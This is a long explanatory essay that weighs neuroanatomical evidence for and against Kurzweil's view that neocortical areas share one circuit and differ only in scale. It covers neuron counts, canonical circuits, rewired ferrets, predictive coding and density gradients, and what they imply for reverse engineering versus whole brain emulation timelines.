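# Whether brain regions differ only in scale, and what that implies for brain emulation timelines

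## The claim that brain regions differ only in scale

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Mammals use it to perceive and move, and people also use it to speak and plan. Some neuroscientists and futurists think it is one small circuit repeated many times, so that the parts serving vision and language work in nearly the same way but receive different signals. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, holds a strong version of this view and has used it to predict when there will be an artificial brain and computers that extend human brains. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), an interview for Fortune magazine, he said that "neocortex is neocortex" and that all of it runs the same algorithm. He conceded that this goes against the spirit of much neuroscience.

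The next year, in the TED talk *Get ready for hybrid thinking*, Kurzweil (2014) extended the claim to human frontal cortex, which he called "a quantitative expansion of neocortex" and not really different in quality. He argued that the added quantity still let our ancestors make a qualitative leap to language, art, science and technology. He expected people to repeat the leap within a few decades by adding neocortex in the cloud, on remote computers.

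A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other neurons, mostly across junctions called synapses. In most of the neocortex, neurons lie in six layers, which differ in the cells they contain and in where those cells send their output. Anatomists divide the neocortex into cortical areas, such as the primary visual cortex at the back of the head, which they distinguish by cell structure, connections or function. The frontal lobe is the front part of each hemisphere. Its rearmost areas control movement, and the part ahead of them is the prefrontal cortex, which people rely on for planning. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure under the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and is not part of the neocortex.

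### The argument and its dates

Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind holds that the basic unit is a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns a pattern and signals when it meets that pattern again. In the TED talk he takes reading as the example. Low in the hierarchy, some modules respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. They pass a probability up to modules for the whole letter, which feed a module for the word "apple". Signals also travel down: once the word module has received A, P, P and L, it makes the modules for E easier to trigger, so even a sloppy E can trigger them. Many levels higher, probably in the frontal cortex, other modules respond to irony or beauty. Kurzweil maintains that these modules are no more sophisticated than the ones for crossbars, and that the complexity is in the hierarchy beneath them, which people build through experience rather than having it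 at birth.

So Kurzweil does not deny that cortical areas do different jobs. He denies that they need different machinery to do them. He sets out most of what follows from this in a self-interview on the website of his 2012 book, on How to Create Mind's *About The Author* page, and the argument has five steps:

1. The neocortex consists of one kind of pattern recognizer, repeated about 300 million times.
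2. Human prefrontal cortex is more of the same tissue, which a larger forehead made room for, and the extra quantity was the main thing that enabled language, art and science.
3. Whoever learns how the recognizers work and how they organize themselves therefore has the method of the whole neocortex, and can recreate it in software.
4. Computers reach the capacity of a brain, which Kurzweil puts at about 10^14 calculations per second, on a date that anyone can read off the falling price of computing. Machines then match human intelligence by 2029.
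5. In the 2030s, devices the size of blood cells link the neocortex to further recognizers in the cloud, and the added quantity produces another leap.

The third step, on which much of the argument depends, is an inference from Kurzweil's separate claims that the neocortex runs one algorithm and that a computer with enough capacity can run any algorithm we understand. The fourth step depends partly on his own model of the modules, which he uses in deriving his latest figure for the brain's speed. The fifth relies on the precedent in the second. In *How to Make a Mind*, an excerpt from the book, Kurzweil (2013) observes that biology cannot now enlarge our frontal lobes even by 10%, and promises that technology will provide billions or trillions of recognizers instead. If something other than extra tissue made the human frontal lobe special, more recognizers might bring only more of what people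 can already do.

The date 2029 has been in use the longest, and its meaning has varied the most. When O'Keefe asked how long it would take to build "a functioning artificial brain", Kurzweil answered 2029. The How to Create a Mind site gives 2029 as the year by which machines will match people in everything people still do better. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives 2029 as his date for a machine passing a Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a machine and with people and cannot tell which is which. He traces that prediction to a 1999 book. He expects the link to the cloud in the 2030s and the Singularity around 2045. The Singularity is his name for the point at which people who have merged with AI have multiplied their intelligence millions of times over.

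Engineers could build a machine that passes a Turing test without anyone having worked out what a patch of cortex does, so a pass in 2029 would confirm the date but not the claim about brain anatomy. Kurzweil connects the two more closely. In the 2024 book he describes deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex. But different mechanisms can produce similar powers, and the argument from brain anatomy depends on the mechanism.

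### Counting the modules

Kurzweil calculated the figure of 300 million modules, although he told the TED audience that he had counted them. In his book, he multiplies about half a million cortical columns by some 60,000 neurons each to get 30 billion neurons, then divides by roughly 100 neurons per module. Any error in the total number of neurons therefore causes a proportional error in the number of modules.

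In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports her group's direct count of the neurons in the human brain. Until then, textbooks had repeated a figure of 100 billion, usually without a source, and the senior neuroscientists she and a colleague asked could not name one either. Her group breaks down the tissue of each brain region into a uniform suspension and counts the cells in that, so the uneven density of neurons in the tissue does not distort the count. She then compares the human totals with those predicted from other primates for a brain of 1.5 kilograms.

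| Part of the brain | Neurons in the human brain | Neurons expected in a primate brain of 1.5 kg | Share of human brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 93 billion | 100% |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 25 billion | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 61 billion | 10% |

(The expected figures come from a separate formula for each part, so they do not add up exactly.)

Sixteen billion neurons would fill 160 million modules of 100 neurons each, or 300 million modules of about 53 each. That count covers the whole cerebral cortex, including older tissue such as the hippocampus, so the neocortex alone must have slightly fewer neurons. Estimates vary with the counting method. Herculano-Houzel cites another recent estimate of 21 to 26 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, which would fill 210 to 260 million modules of 100. Kurzweil's total is between 15% and nearly 90% too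 high, depending on the estimate.

This error has little effect on his forecast. Kurzweil says the computing that a fixed sum buys doubles every sixteen months, and at that rate an error of 90% moves a hardware date by about fifteen months. The date moves earlier, since fewer modules need less computing. But the arithmetic isn't evidence for the modules, because one can divide any number of neurons by 100 whether or not the cortex contains units of that size.

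Kurzweil also often says that the neocortex makes up 80% of the human brain. That is about right by mass, but the cerebral cortex holds only 19% of the brain's neurons, while the cerebellum holds four fifths of them in a tenth of the mass. Even if the neocortex is perfectly uniform, it accounts for fewer than one in five of the brain's neurons. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges that the cerebellum has more neurons. He replies, in effect, that the neocortex handles most higher-order functions, and that people with a damaged cerebellum can still direct their actions deliberately, though with effort and poor coordination. That is a fair reply if the goal is a machine that thinks, but not if the goal is to copy a brain, because the copy has to include the cerebellum.

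### Three readings of "differ only in scale"

People who say that brain regions differ only in scale may mean any of three things.

The claim that brain regions differ only in scale may mean that cortical areas share a structure, with the same cell types in the same layers and the same pattern of connections. Neuroscientists call such a proposed standard pattern a canonical circuit. The claim may also mean that the areas share an algorithm, so that each performs the same operation on whatever input it gets. The hypothesis of cortical uniformity, which goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle in the 1970s, combines both ideas. Or the claim may mean that human frontal cortex is as large as one would expect in a primate with a brain that size.

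The claim about size belongs to allometry, the study of how the parts of a body scale with the whole. Herculano-Houzel finds that across primates other than humans, brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.056, so a brain with ten times the neurons is about 11 times as heavy. In rodents the power is 1.55, and a brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get bigger. A rodent brain of human weight would have only 12 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, 92% of the primate prediction, so she calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The fit is looser for the cortex, which has 16 billion neurons, under two thirds of the expected 25 billion. Her counts at that date covered only large divisions of the brain, so they provide no direct evidence about the frontal lobe.

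Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Two patches of cortex with the same cells and wiring plan could perform different operations if their synapses differed in strength or if different chemical signals acted on them, just as two identical computer chips can run different programs. A shared algorithm also does not require a shared structure, and Kurzweil's proposal to run the neocortex's algorithm on silicon depends on this. If a computer can carry out the operation without cortical layers, two cortical areas could presumably carry it out with different layers.

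Whether a brain region is the size that primate scaling predicts doesn't determine whether its circuits differ from those of other regions. The human cerebellum has roughly the predicted number of neurons, yet its circuitry is very different from that of the neocortex. A prefrontal cortex of exactly the predicted size could likewise contain circuits found nowhere else. Conversely, if evolution had added identical modules faster at the front of the human brain than elsewhere, human frontal cortex would be larger than predicted but still consist of ordinary neocortex.

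Kurzweil's story sounds rather like that last case. He told the TED audience that other primates have a slanted brow and "don't have the frontal cortex". This is literally false, because monkeys and apes have frontal lobes. If he meant that the human frontal lobe is disproportionately large, his claim conflicts with the allometric reading but not with uniformity. Showing that human frontal cortex is no larger than expected therefore neither refutes nor establishes the common algorithm.

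Kurzweil's second step requires a large absolute number of neurons, whatever the proportions, and Herculano-Houzel's work gives this some support. She argues that absolute numbers explain differences in ability between species better than brain size relative to body size does. Because neurons work in combination, she expects ability to rise faster than their number, perhaps with thresholds, and a threefold difference in neurons may matter much more between large brains than between small ones. She is more cautious than Kurzweil about the leap to human abilities. She thinks humans probably differ from other animals in the extent and combination of their abilities, and that a steady increase in neurons may produce what only looks like a jump. She also leaves room for changes in particular cortical areas and in the white matter that connects them. None of this tests whether the cortical areas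 share an algorithm.

### Reverse engineering, simulation and emulation

"Building an artificial brain", like "differ only in scale", is a loose phrase. Kurzweil usually means reverse engineering, which he describes as understanding the brain's methods and recreating them in a computer of sufficient capacity. The result would work on the brain's principles but would not copy any particular person's brain. On the How to Create a Mind site, he says that even a perfect neocortex with all 300 million recognizers would do nothing useful without an education.

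Kurzweil has also described a different project, whole brain emulation. In Partisan Review, Kurzweil (2000) imagined scanning his own brain, with 2035 as the example year, and recreating it in a neural computer that would act as if it were Ray Kurzweil. The engineers would have to understand the brain's local processes, but not necessarily how the whole brain works. Emulation requires a great deal of measurement that reverse engineering doesn't need.

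*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal process. An emulation does so by implementing the target's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But a diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the stored trace of the memory or report that there is none.

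To decide what counts, Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions:

- the accuracy of the connections
- the share of neurons included
- the variety of cell types
- plasticity, meaning how far connections can change
- the detail with which the model represents each neuron
- neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts whole circuits
- the fineness of the time steps

At the simulation end of the scale, a model has artificial wiring, one type of neuron and no real representation of time. At the other end, it has many cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and a complete connectome (a map of the neurons and their synapses) with every connection verified. The group marks on this grid the levels that a model must reach to be a "minimal brain emulation". A model that reaches them is only a candidate, and researchers still have to compare its predictions with a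 biological brain to determine whether it is faithful.

They also require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90% of the target's neurons, which is about 77 billion for a human. A complete model of the cerebral cortex would include only 19%. Even if the modellers added everything else outside the cerebellum, they would still need about 60 billion of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons. A machine built from Kurzweil's 300 million recognizers would fall far short of the threshold and would contain no measured connections. By these definitions, it could be successful reverse engineering, and perhaps a simulation of human conversation, but it would not be an emulation of anyone.

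The distinction matters for timelines because a uniform neocortex would help reverse engineering more than it would help the emulation of a particular person. A reverse engineer could study one patch and apply the lesson everywhere. Someone emulating a particular person would learn from that patch how the local machinery works, but would still have to measure the rest. On Kurzweil's theory, the modules start out alike and experience organizes them, so the differences between adult neocortices must lie largely in the connections. His 2000 essay places skills, memories and personality in the patterns of connection between neurons and in the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. The more alike the modules are, the more of the person lies in the connections, and nobody can infer one person's connections from a standard circuit.

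## Evidence that the neocortex repeats one circuit

The idea of cortical uniformity grew out of Mountcastle's work at Johns Hopkins University, where he discovered in the 1950s that neurons in a cat's touch cortex form columns running from the surface down to the white matter. In 1978 he proposed that such columns do much the same thing everywhere in the neocortex.

Jeff Hawkins popularized the argument in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, and the online essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes his version at length. He starts from the observation that the areas for hearing, touch, movement and speech have the same layers, cell types and connections, and differ so subtly that trained anatomists cannot agree on the differences. Tissue that looks the same may well perform the same operation. If so, something outside the tissue must make one area visual and another motor. Mountcastle proposed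 that this was what each area connects to, such as the eyes, the muscles or the rest of the brain, and he thought the connections also explained why areas look slightly different. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". It follows that working out the local circuit in one area would teach us something about all of them.

Hawkins called the shared operation an algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle wrote only of a "qualitatively similar" processing function. He never proposed what the operation was. He also distinguished his idea from the psychologist Karl Lashley's equipotentiality, which is roughly the view that one part of the cortex can stand in for another. On Mountcastle's view, a motor area can have the same kind of circuit as other areas and still be irreplaceable,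 because no other area has its connections to the muscles.

The doubtful step is inferring a similar operation from similar tissue. The strength of that inference depends on how similar the tissue is, and at what level of detail.

### Counting neurons from the surface down

The best-known neuron counts come from Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*. The Oxford group cut cortex into sections 25 micrometers thick and counted every neuron in a strip 30 micrometers wide, from the surface to the white matter. They sampled six areas in every species, using three macaque brains and two each from mice, rats, cats and humans.

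| Average neurons per strip | Motor | Touch | Frontal | Temporal | Parietal | Primary visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 112 | 111 | 111 | 105 | 112 |
| Rat | 108 | 107 | 104 | 108 | 105 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 107 | 108 | 114 | 111 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 109 | 112 | 110 | 115 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 104 | 259 |

All but two of the averages lie between 102 and 115, even though human cortex is thicker than mouse cortex and its neurons are farther apart. Both exceptions come from the primary visual cortex of primates, which has about two and a half times as many neurons. The group found the same excess in five other primates, from bushbabies to a chimpanzee. In a tree shrew, they counted 110 neurons in the part of the visual cortex that serves one eye and 193 in the part that serves both. A cutting error provided a check on the method. One macaque's visual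 cortex gave only about 170 neurons per strip, and the group then discovered that the sections were 15 micrometers thick instead of 25.

Rockel and colleagues concluded that a larger neocortex has more of the same units, set side by side. They also gave a mechanism for Mountcastle's point about connections. Fibers from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, end mostly in layer 4, and an area that receives many of them takes on the grainy look of sensory cortex. An area that sends many fibers to other parts of the cortex has a thicker layer 3 with larger cells.

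The counts measure only how many neurons a strip contains, not how they connect. For the wiring, the group relied on other studies, which had found similar local connections in several areas. The figure of 110 neurons depends on the width of the strip, so its closeness to the 100 neurons in each of Kurzweil's modules doesn't make it a natural unit. A strip twice as wide would have held 220. The group chose the width partly because physiologists had measured the narrowest functional columns at about 30 micrometers, and warned that the strip might not match the simplest anatomical unit.

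The primate visual cortex is a bigger difficulty because it shows that evolution can change the number of neurons in one area without changing it in the others. Rockel and colleagues suspected that other specialized areas, such as Broca's area for speech, might also have extra neurons, and later counts did find differences in neuron density.

### A signal's route through the layers

Douglas and colleagues proposed a canonical circuit in 1991, based on the primary visual cortex of the cat. Signals from the eye pass through the thalamus and arrive weakly at layer 4. Neurons in the cortex amplify them by exciting one another, while inhibitory neurons limit the activity. Layer 4 excites layers 2 and 3, which send signals to other cortical areas and to layer 5. Layer 5 sends signals back to layers 2 and 3, and out of the cortex to structures that include centers for movement. It also excites layer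 6, which sends signals back to the thalamus.

*Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a philosophical paper, notes that the wiring in diagrams of this circuit comes from recordings and cell staining in one area of the cat neocortex, and that the circuit's proponents assume it repeats in other areas and species.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025), a review updated in November 2026, describes an electron microscopy reconstruction of a complete column of mouse touch cortex. The reconstruction confirmed the strong connections among cells of the same type, and revealed one inhibitory arrangement repeated in every layer and a strong direct path from layer 4 to layer 5. Other teams have found connections from layer 5 up to layers 2 and 3, and have shown that the thalamus can drive layer 5 without going through layer 4. The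 route found in the cat is therefore one of several that operate in parallel. *Dynamics of neocortical networks* (Luhmann, 2023) adds that chemical signals from deeper structures influence all this processing.

Granier and colleagues believe that a few tables, listing which cell types connect to which, can summarize the wiring of the whole cortex. The simplest version has one table for connections within an area, one for connections up to higher areas and one for connections back down. Part of their argument is that the genome, at about 10^9 bits, is too small to list the cortex's roughly 10^14 synapses individually, so genes must encode rules for making them. This argument supports rules well but gives little reason to think that the whole cortex shares one set. In their scheme, a table for ten cell types and four kinds of connection takes 200 bits, so the genome has room for many such tables.

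The three large reconstructions in their review come from mouse touch cortex, mouse visual cortex and human temporal cortex. None comes from prefrontal cortex, where Kurzweil's argument most depends on the circuit being the same. They also acknowledge specializations in particular areas, and note that gene activity varies greatly between areas in excitatory neurons but not in inhibitory neurons. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes this objection more strongly and treats the differences between regions as biologically necessary.

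### Giving an area the wrong input

If the circuit is general-purpose, an area that receives unfamiliar signals should learn to use them. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) describes the most direct experiment, which used newborn ferrets. The experimenters destroyed one of the usual targets of the fibers from the eye and cut the auditory input to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibers from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

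When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles and formed a map of those angles, somewhat less orderly than the one in normal visual cortex. The connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those of visual cortex, although the experimenters had not altered them directly. In a follow-up, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They still could after the experimenters destroyed the ordinary visual pathway on that side. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting the light but still detected the sound. Another team routed visual signals into the touch cortex of hamsters and found similar responses to angle and direction.

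In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer say they think the field has read too much into such results. They reserve the word reorganization for cases where an area gets a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby affects behavior. The ferrets meet the first condition, and the map of angles suggests they meet the second. But the behavioral test only required the animals to notice a light, and any area that detects signals might be enough for that. Makin and Krakauer also point out that auditory and visual cortex already have similar basic architecture, and that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual input had gone to prefrontal cortex.

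Makin and Krakauer's criticism weakens Mountcastle's hypothesis less than it may seem to. They explain the ferret results by a computation that does not depend on which sense supplies the input, and the original experimenters likewise suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar, stereotyped operations on whatever input they receive. For those areas, this is nearly Mountcastle's hypothesis. Makin and Krakauer reject a different claim, that cortex can take on a function it was not already equipped to perform.

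The evidence from blind people is weaker. Their visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and people who navigate by echoes appear to use it too. In one experiment, blind readers made twice as many Braille errors when magnetic pulses disrupted activity at the back of the head as when the pulses went into the air. Makin and Krakauer find the size of this effect suspicious, because the same pulses did less harm over the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex was only helping to process touch. Later experiments impaired the processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have come from disrupted language rather than touch. The pulses' effects also spread to other parts of the brain. Most of the non-visual responses occur in higher visual areas, which may handle several senses in sighted people as well, so blindness could just be strengthening existing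 inputs.

*How uniform is the neocortex?* describes a man who had the entire left half of his brain surgically removed at age five. He has above-average intelligence, graduated from college and has been steadily employed. Since most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, his right hemisphere seems to have taken over that function.

The objection from latent capacity is strong here. Brain scans of children who had left-hemisphere strokes around birth show language activity in the matching areas on the right. Those areas are also active, though less so, when healthy people process language, and damage to the right hemisphere in infancy can impair language too. The right hemisphere may therefore have expanded its existing role in language. Most infants who have such strokes grow up with lasting disabilities. That is hard to reconcile with tissue that can learn anything, although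 Mountcastle could answer that a stroke destroys connections along with the circuit.

The hemisphere case is also hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that the quantity of neocortex was the main thing that made language and science possible, because this man has about half the usual quantity. Dean and colleagues mention a related puzzle. When surgeons cut the main connection between the hemispheres, each half has only its own neurons to work with, yet the patients lose nothing on standard intelligence tests. Kurzweil could reply that half a human neocortex still contains billions of neurons, but he would then need to explain why the other half adds so little.

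### General learning or preset programs

The results from the rewired ferrets can also be explained without a general-purpose circuit. Stem cells start out much alike and become different tissues depending on their surroundings. Cortical areas could likewise inherit several programs and start whichever one suits their input, as *How uniform is the neocortex?* concedes. The ferret's auditory cortex would then have switched to a ready-made program for vision instead of learning to see. This explanation works less well for skills that evolution never prepared anyone for, such as judging a position in the board game Go, which people would have to assemble from several older abilities.

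Powell, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Common modular architecture across diverse cortical areas in early development*, recorded spontaneous activity in the visual, auditory, touch, parietal and prefrontal cortex of young ferrets. They did this one to two weeks before the animals' eyes and ear canals opened, when much sensory experience could not yet have shaped the cortex. In all five areas, neurons fired together in patches a few hundred micrometers across. The patches repeated every 0.83 to 0.92 millimeters on average, with no significant difference between areas, and distant patches tended to be active together. But activity stood out from its surroundings most in visual cortex and least in touch cortex, which also had a smaller variety of patterns than visual cortex.

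This is the best direct evidence that prefrontal cortex starts out like the rest of the cortex. It doesn't settle the dispute about preset programs, because tissue that later switches to one of several programs would also look uniform at the start. The recordings show how activity is arranged in space, but not what the neurons compute. A later study, *Developmental maturation of millimeter-scale functional networks across brain areas*, treats it as still unclear how closely different areas mature in sync.

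### What the common operation might be

The best-known candidate is predictive coding, the theory that each cortical area predicts the activity of the area below it and receives back only the errors in its prediction. Kurzweil's reader, for example, has seen A, P, P and L and comes to a smudged letter. An area that handles words predicts an E. An area that handles letters then predicts an upright stroke with three bars and sends this prediction down to an area that handles strokes. On the page, the lowest bar is missing. The upright and the other two bars match the prediction and cause no further activity, so the only signal going up is an error about the lowest bar.

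The letter is either an F or a badly printed E. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of E over F are the odds before looking at the ink, multiplied by how well the ink fits E relative to F. Suppose the word makes E twenty times as likely as F, but the ink fits F three times as well as E. The odds are then 20 to 3 in favor of E, a probability of about 87%, and the person reads "apple".

Kurzweil's modules send a probability upward, whereas in predictive coding the upward signal is the prediction error. The same hierarchy of areas could support either scheme, so its existence is not evidence for one over the other.

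In 2012, Bastos and colleagues assigned the parts of predictive coding to cortical layers. *Recursive Gaussian Processes and the Bayesian Brain* (2026) describes their circuit: cells in layers 2 and 3 send errors up, and cells in layers 5 and 6 send predictions down. The anatomy only partly matches. In the primate data that Granier and colleagues cite, upward connections start in layers 3 and 5 and downward ones in layers 2 and 6, so layers 2 and 5 project in the opposite direction from the one proposed. One team also placed the mouse cortex at only 19% on a scale where 0% is a random arrangement of upward and downward connections and 100% is a perfect hierarchy. Some physiological evidence supports the circuit, including a strong error-correction signal in a type of inhibitory cell in mouse parietal cortex. But it is unclear whether local circuits in general calculate the difference between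 a prediction and an input.

In 2004 Hawkins also described a hierarchy, in which lines combine into noses and noses into faces. His company, Numenta, has since developed a rival to predictive coding in which each column does much more. According to *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model* (2025), columns learn the structure of objects and use sensory input to infer which object is present. A column in touch cortex could thus have its own model of a coffee cup, whereas in predictive coding a higher area would represent the cup and the lower one would predict edges and textures.

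*How uniform is the neocortex?* counts the existence of a plausible candidate for a common operation as some evidence for uniformity, but this evidence is weak because it shows only that such an operation could exist. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* comes closer to a test. The researchers trained a model network to predict its future input, and it developed connections much like those in mouse primary visual cortex, including links between cells that prefer similar angles or directions of motion. This supports prediction as a principle in one area. Showing that it is the principle throughout the neocortex would require repeating the comparison in areas far from the senses.

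### What deep learning adds

*How uniform is the neocortex?* describes its author's earlier guess that recognizing images, speaking and playing Go each needed different, possibly very complicated, machinery. Deep learning changed the author's mind. One general method, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors on a large set of data, matched or beat people at all three. Go was the biggest surprise, because judging a position takes strategy and a small change on the board can reverse the judgment. Without looking ahead at possible moves, AlphaGo Zero's network earned a rating of 3,055. An earlier version that did look ahead, and that had beaten the European champion five games to none, was rated 3,144.

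These results show that a single learning method can handle such different tasks in machines, which makes a general rule in the cortex more plausible. But they don't show that the cortex uses the same method, or that it uses only one. Engineers also choose the training data and the goal separately for each task, and different brain areas may have different goals built in.

Granier and colleagues show that a circuit with some cortical features could run backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each connection contributed to an error. They found the circuit by having a computer search through possible wirings of two cell types. A larger network with that wiring reached 96% accuracy on a small classification task. The circuit has no inhibitory neurons and assumes a strict hierarchy, so it is far from a real cortex. More importantly, their framework can also produce predictive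 coding and other learning methods, given different model cells and connections. They call the cortex's own algorithm "as yet unknown".

Comparing what networks and brains learn has not identified the algorithm either. In 2011 Saxe and colleagues ran several learning algorithms and found that all gave similar results, which resembled the responses of neurons in primary sensory cortex, and that none was clearly best. Dean and colleagues at Google cited this finding and the rewired ferret experiments to defend the idea of a single algorithm. They also cited a proposal that motor cortex performs the same kind of Bayesian inference as the sensory areas, with coordinated muscle patterns in place of sensory features.

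Their conclusion was narrower than Kurzweil's. They saw some evidence for one algorithm in the primary visual, auditory, touch and motor areas, but thought it premature to extend the claim to the areas just beyond, and said even less was known about prefrontal cortex. They thought planning needs more sophisticated inference than the existing candidate algorithms offered, because people must order tasks in time and fit smaller goals inside larger ones. They allowed that the primary areas might have the same ability and that no one had noticed it. Fourteen years later, in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Michael Berry recommends looking for the key computations in local circuits while "assuming that they are roughly repeated across brain areas".

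## Evidence that brain regions differ in kind

Everyone in this debate accepts that cortical areas differ, but they disagree about whether the areas are one circuit with different settings or different circuits. If a property changes smoothly from the back of the brain to the front, an engineer could probably treat it as a setting. A sharp break at the edge of an area, or a type of cell that exists in only one place, is harder to treat that way.

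This test is rough, because a small change in a system's settings can alter what it does. In the talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2014) mentions models by his colleague X. J. Wang in which fairly minor parameter changes produce different kinds of behavior. Marcus argues against the idea of a single cortical circuit, but he counts these models as a point in its favor.

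### Neurons under the surface

Collins, Airey and colleagues (2010), in *Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates*, counted neurons across whole cortical hemispheres from galagos (small nocturnal primates), an owl monkey, a macaque and a baboon. They cut each hemisphere into pieces and turned each piece into a suspension of cell nuclei, as Herculano-Houzel's group did with the human brain. Young, Collins and Kaas (2013), in *Cell and neuron densities in the primary motor cortex of primates*, describe the resulting pattern. Primary visual cortex is the densest, other visual areas are also dense, the primary areas for touch and hearing are denser than their surroundings, and motor cortex is sparse. In the three galagos they examined, primary visual cortex held 146 million neurons per gram and motor cortex held 29 million.

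Rockel and colleagues had instead counted the neurons beneath a fixed area of surface. By that measure, the galagos' visual cortex had 182,000 neurons per square millimeter and their motor cortex had 69,000. The ratio falls from 5 to about 2.7 because motor cortex is thicker, which is close to the excess that Rockel's group had found in primate visual cortex. The main disagreement is over the rest of the neocortex, which Rockel and colleagues thought was uniform.

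Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, reanalyzed the counts and found that the number of neurons under a patch of cortical surface varies about fivefold, with the fewest toward the front. Most of the variation runs along one axis, and in the baboon a smooth curve along that axis accounts for 81% of the variation in density among 141 samples. Cortical thickness varies only about twofold, because neurons are packed more tightly where there are more of them. Cahalane and colleagues suggest this is why the gradient had escaped notice.

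Carlo and Stevens (2013) reported the opposite in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*. They repeated the 1980 experiment with modern stereology, which estimates cell numbers from thin sections without the old sources of bias, and confirmed the original result.

Part of the explanation is that the two groups sampled different places. Cahalane and colleagues point out that the 1980 counts covered six sites, only one of them in the frontal cortex ahead of the motor areas. According to *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, a direct reply to the replication, Carlo and Stevens counted neurons in motor, touch, parietal and temporal areas, which leaves out prefrontal cortex.

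The two sides also disagree about how much variation still counts as uniform. The mouse researchers counted neurons in 18 areas and found a 4.5-fold range, from about 25,000 per square millimeter in orbital cortex, at the front, to 111,000 in the touch area for the limbs. Their figures for individual animals vary widely, so the exact extremes are uncertain. But they calculate that Carlo and Stevens's measurements, which Carlo and Stevens took as confirming uniformity, imply a range of 72,600 to 115,400, with the top more than 50% higher than the bottom. Later stereological counts in the macaque found about 170,000 in the second visual area, compared with 250,000 in primary visual cortex and typically about 100,000 elsewhere. The evidence favors variation, and even stereology, the method that supported uniformity, has now found more than one exception.

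Whether the variation is gradual or abrupt depends partly on the species. Cahalane and colleagues compare the primate cortex to a staircase, with an overall slope and separate steps. In the baboon, primary sensory areas are 1.26 times as dense as the slope predicts for their location. They attribute the slope to developmental timing. Neurons form for longer at the back of the cortex, up to three weeks longer than in some frontal regions in the macaque, so more of them accumulate there. On this account, the slope is a difference in quantity, produced by the same process running for different lengths of time.

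The mouse researchers found a break between the visual areas and everything else instead of such a slope. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, saw the same break in a human hemisphere, which they cut into 101 slices. Occipital cortex, at the back, had its own relationship between volume and number of neurons. Prefrontal cortex followed the same relationship as the remaining cortex but differed in its long-range wiring, with the largest share of neurons sending fibers through the white matter and the thinnest fibers on average. The hemisphere came from one 65-year-old woman, and each slice mixed many areas. Ribeiro and colleagues also drew the occipital border where the data changed, not at an anatomical landmark, so the break may look cleaner than it is.

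These counts partly support Kurzweil, since the clearest break is at the visual cortex and not at the front. But even though neuron density changes gradually, prefrontal cortex isn't just more of the same tissue, because a patch of it generally contains fewer neurons than a patch of the same size farther back. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) found the usual decline toward the front, except in a prefrontal region with unusually dense neurons.

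### Larger cells and fainter layers

Where neurons are sparser, each has more room for its branches. Most neurons in the neocortex are pyramidal cells, which excite other cells and receive most of their own excitatory input on tiny protrusions called spines. The number of spines on a cell therefore roughly indicates how many excitatory inputs it combines.

The neuroscientist Guy Elston and his colleagues filled about 2,000 pyramidal cells with dye, in 27 areas of the macaque cortex, and measured the branches near the base of each cell. *Parallel Development of Chromatin Patterns, Neuron Morphology, and Connections* reports that cells in the primary sensory and motor areas had the smallest branching fields. Cells in the cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the hemisphere, had the largest, with ten times the area of those in primary visual cortex. *Pyramidal cell development* reports that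 cells become larger and carry more spines at each stage from primary visual cortex to the temporal areas that recognize objects, and also along a series of touch areas. Prefrontal cells are among the spiniest.

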